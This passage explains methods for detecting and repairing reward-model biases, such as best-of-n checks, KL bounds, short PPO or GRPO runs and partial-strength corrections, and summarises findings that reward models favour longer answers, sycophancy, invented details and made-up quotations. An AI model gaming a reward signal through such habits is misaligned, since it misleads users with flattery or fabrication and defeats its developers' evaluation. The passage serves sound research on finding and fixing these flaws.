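Developers can check for a bias towards longer answers without a full training run. They can use best-of-n sampling, which draws several answers from the starting policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and see whether the selected answers are longer than average. Shapira and colleagues used a similar method to test for sycophancy.

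Best-of-n explores only part of the ground that training can cover. Wen and colleagues use a standard formula for how far it moves from the starting policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 3.2 for 64, so quadrupling the number of samples adds less than 1.4. A long PPO run with a weak KL penalty can move further from the starting policy and reach answers that policy would almost never write. A short PPO or GRPO run is a better check on such answers, but it takes more compute and its results also depend on the training algorithm.

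*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends repeating these tests with at least two starting policies from different lineages and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. A single figure for a repaired reward model's length bias won't be much use if the model lengthens one policy's answers and shortens another's. The researchers also advise reporting the spread of the scores before and after a repair. A repair that shrinks the differences in reward acts like a larger β without changing accuracy. The policy then moves less from its starting point, which a developer could mistake for evidence that the repair removed the bias.

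If quality falls after a repair, testing weaker versions of it can help explain why. A developer might apply a quarter, half and three-quarters of the length correction and run best-of-n with each. If quality improves at half strength, the full correction went too far. If every version makes the answers worse, length was probably a useful sign of completeness, and the developer needs a different repair.

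The list of features to track remains a weak point. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched automatically for biases in the reward model from the GRPO experiment, and *Reward Bias Substitution* summarises their results. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured ten that a strong language model disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. They warn that a policy trained against the reward model might not learn any of these habits. Their search didn't measure expressed confidence, the feature that changed when the researchers penalised length.
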